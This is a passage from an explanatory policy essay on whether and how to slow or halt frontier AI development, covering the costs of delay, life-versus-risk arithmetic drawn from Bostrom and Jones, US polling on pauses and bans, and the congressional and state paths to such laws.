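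Pacing mostly postpones income. If a better model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, releasing it 90 days late would cost its developer about $5 billion in sales. The developer could use some of its research chips to serve customers in the meantime. A company that waits alone also loses customers and researchers to its rivals. According to Rodriguez, this is why OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A rule for all developers would prevent most of these losses to rivals.

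Amodei's support for such a rule suggests that Anthropic could cope with it, but is little evidence of how much pacing would burden smaller developers or the public.

### Lives against risk

The largest possible harm from delay is lost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 60 million a year. If AI would eventually cure everything that kills them, a one-year delay would push the cures back by a year, and the people who died in that year would not get them.

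The 60 million people who die each year are 0.73% of the roughly 8.2 billion alive now. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.73 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. If AI would have saved only a tenth of them, 0.07 points would be enough.

How hard that is depends on how large the danger was to begin with.

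| Chance of extinction without the delay | Share of the risk a year must remove if AI would save all 60 million | Share if AI would save a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 7% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 3% | 0.3% |

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. By that estimate, even a modestly useful year of safety research would be worth the wait. Someone who put the risk below 0.73% would reject any delay that led to 60 million deaths, however well researchers used it.

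The figure of 60 million is close to the worst case for delay. New drugs need trials, poor countries often get them late, and some people die in wars and accidents that medicine can't prevent. Researchers could also keep looking for cures with existing models during a halt.

#### What the sum leaves out

Counting lives gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a baby. Suppose instead that we count years of life, that each person AI saved would gain ten more years, and that the average person alive today has 40 years left. A year's delay would then lose 600 million years of life, against 328 billion in an extinction, and the break-even would fall to 0.18 percentage points. If AI let everyone live for many centuries, each death would lose roughly the same number of years in either case, and the break-even would return to about 0.73.

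The calculation also assumes that AI won't kill the people it saves from disease. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of people saved would fall by about a tenth, which would lower the break-even to roughly 0.66 points.

Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. Including just ten future people for every person alive now would cut the break-even from 0.73 to about 0.07. But a delay would also postpone any help advanced AI might give in preventing pandemics or wars. And if China kept going during an American halt, the United States might bear the full losses from the delay without lowering the risk at all.

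#### Bostrom's patient

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that building superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for someone with a fatal disease, because everyone alive will die anyway without a great advance in medicine.

He starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

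(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, taking them from 40 more years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people are proposing that exact choice, so Bostrom's work on timing is more useful. He assumes the risk falls as safety research progresses, and asks how long to wait. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and research is slow. Waiting makes little sense if research is very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slow, because waiting achieves almost nothing. Caring less about the distant future generally favours waiting longer. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This supports pacing more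 than a 20-year halt, but it doesn't address the concern that a model could be dangerous inside the laboratory.

The model may overstate the harm of short delays. If people died at a constant rate and had 40 years left on average, 2.5% of them would die each year. The real figure is 0.73%, because so many people are young. Bostrom also accepts that the best delay could be much longer, perhaps 50 years, if other medical advances were about to extend life. Existing AI might help produce those advances during a halt.

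Patients accept the risks of surgery for themselves, whereas an AI developer would be imposing risks on everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom is more cautious than his 97% figure suggests. In his introduction to the paper's online version, he says he left out the interests of future generations and other important factors. In 2003 he had shown that counting those generations could in theory justify very long delays.

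#### Jones's planner

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about income in 2024. In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner who cares about everyone's wellbeing decides how many years to run the AI.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best time to stop is after:

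1 ÷ 0.01 − 6 ÷ 0.10 = 40 years

By then the chance of extinction would have reached about 33%. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the last, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, when the total risk would be about 4%. So whether the policy is reckless or cautious can depend on a fairly technical assumption about how much rich people enjoy extra money.

According to Bostrom's summary of Jones's paper, the planner can accept far more risk if AI also reduces deaths. In both models, longer lives justify much more risk than higher incomes do. But in Jones's model the risk never falls, so the planner has no reason to wait for better safety research. Bostrom's model is closer to the choice governments face, because the main argument for a halt is that waiting could make AI safer.

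### Do people want to slow AI, pause it or ban it?

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast and only 8% said it was moving too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But in a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be difficult while slowing down.

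Support for a pause depends on how pollsters describe it. In *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight asked about a temporary pause that "some experts" had proposed "until stronger regulations are in place", and two-thirds were in favour. A year later, Public First asked people in a poll for Politico to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% of Americans chose the pause, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Verasight's question included an expert endorsement but no reason to continue. The incidents of 2026 should have made a pause more popular, so the wording probably explains much of the lower figure in the later poll. Public First also polled five other countries, and support for a pause was between 45% and 51% in all six.

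Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68% support for the Sanders–Casar plan, with 63% support among Republicans. The poll asked about the temporary pause and the permanent ban together, so some people may have wanted only one of them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. A ban looks less popular when people have a middle option. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no restrictions. The institute campaigns for such measures, and it ran the survey before the July break-in.

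The closest result on public support for nationalisation comes from *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), in which 69% supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. But many people would like a free share in a valuable company without wanting government officials to run it.

The table compares these questions with one from Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

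| What people had to judge | Who answered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | US adults, September 2026 | 64%, 27%, 8% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | Registered voters, December 2025 | About 80% to 20% | Balara |
| Pausing more advanced models, or continuing | More than 2,000 people in the US, September 2026 | 48% to 31% | Common Dreams |
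| A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | 67% for, 16% against | Verasight |
| A temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | 68% for, 25% against | Common Dreams |
| Making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund | Americans, July 2026 | 69% for | Stanciuc |

Auditing may fit public opinion best. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. People most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. They also ranked AI below inflation and the economy, so if a halt hurt their savings, support for it could shrink quickly.

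Many people would feel they were giving something up under a halt. *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that 57% of respondents to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey expected AI to help medical research, the only area where optimism clearly outweighed concern. A halt that let hospitals and scientists keep using existing models would be easier to defend to people who feel this way.

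### Four Republicans or eleven

Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Democrats had won at least 259 House seats in November, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Earlier reports put the House figure lower. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
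| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Finding four Republican senators to support a bill looks possible. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI to slow down, names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republicans who have pushed for action. He thinks finding enough votes to override a veto would be very hard at the current level of concern, unless Democrats weakened the bill until it did little. AP also reports no consensus among lawmakers on whether federal law should override state laws.

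Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how Trump is handling AI, but this may not change his mind because he can't run again. Republicans who face voters in 2028 have more reason to care. Trump's talks with Xi suggest that he doesn't oppose every safety measure, and he might sign a bill he could present as his own achievement.

#### Bills that Trump would find hard to veto

Congress can attach AI measures to laws the government needs, such as the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties already support adding chip restrictions to this year's bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Wiblin suggests using such a deal to fund CAISI properly. Trump can still veto a defence bill. He did so in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days.

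Adding AI measures to a defence bill works best when both parties already like them. Wiblin thinks large majorities might back whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports, kill switches and a rule that companies must secure their models against Chinese theft before training better ones. A halt would be much harder to add, because Trump and the industry would fight the whole bill to stop it. Sanders's tax on AI shares might avoid the filibuster as part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

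Committees can hold hearings without his signature. They could question company staff under oath about unreleased models and embarrassing safety test results, and the answers might win over some of the missing Republicans.

#### The states

State laws don't need Trump's signature either. Democrats took full control of six more states and will hold 30 governorships, six more than before. Wiblin wants California to act immediately, as a stopgap until Congress can. Companies would find it hard to ignore California, where several of them have their headquarters, but the state can't negotiate with China or control chip exports.

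Congress could also override state laws, but it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Voters' answers again depend on the question. In the Annenberg survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead. But Public Citizen, which opposes overriding state laws, cites a poll in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one.

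#### What could make a halt possible?

Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill next year, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, and Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals. AP reports that a new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier development. It is modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, which also had most of the public on its side. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election.

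Wiblin thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in would win over Trump or enough of Congress. He expects a frightened public to demand something simple, probably a ban on superintelligence, from legislators who know much less about AI than those working on it now. He wants people to draft good laws in advance, because Congress might have only days or weeks to choose one.
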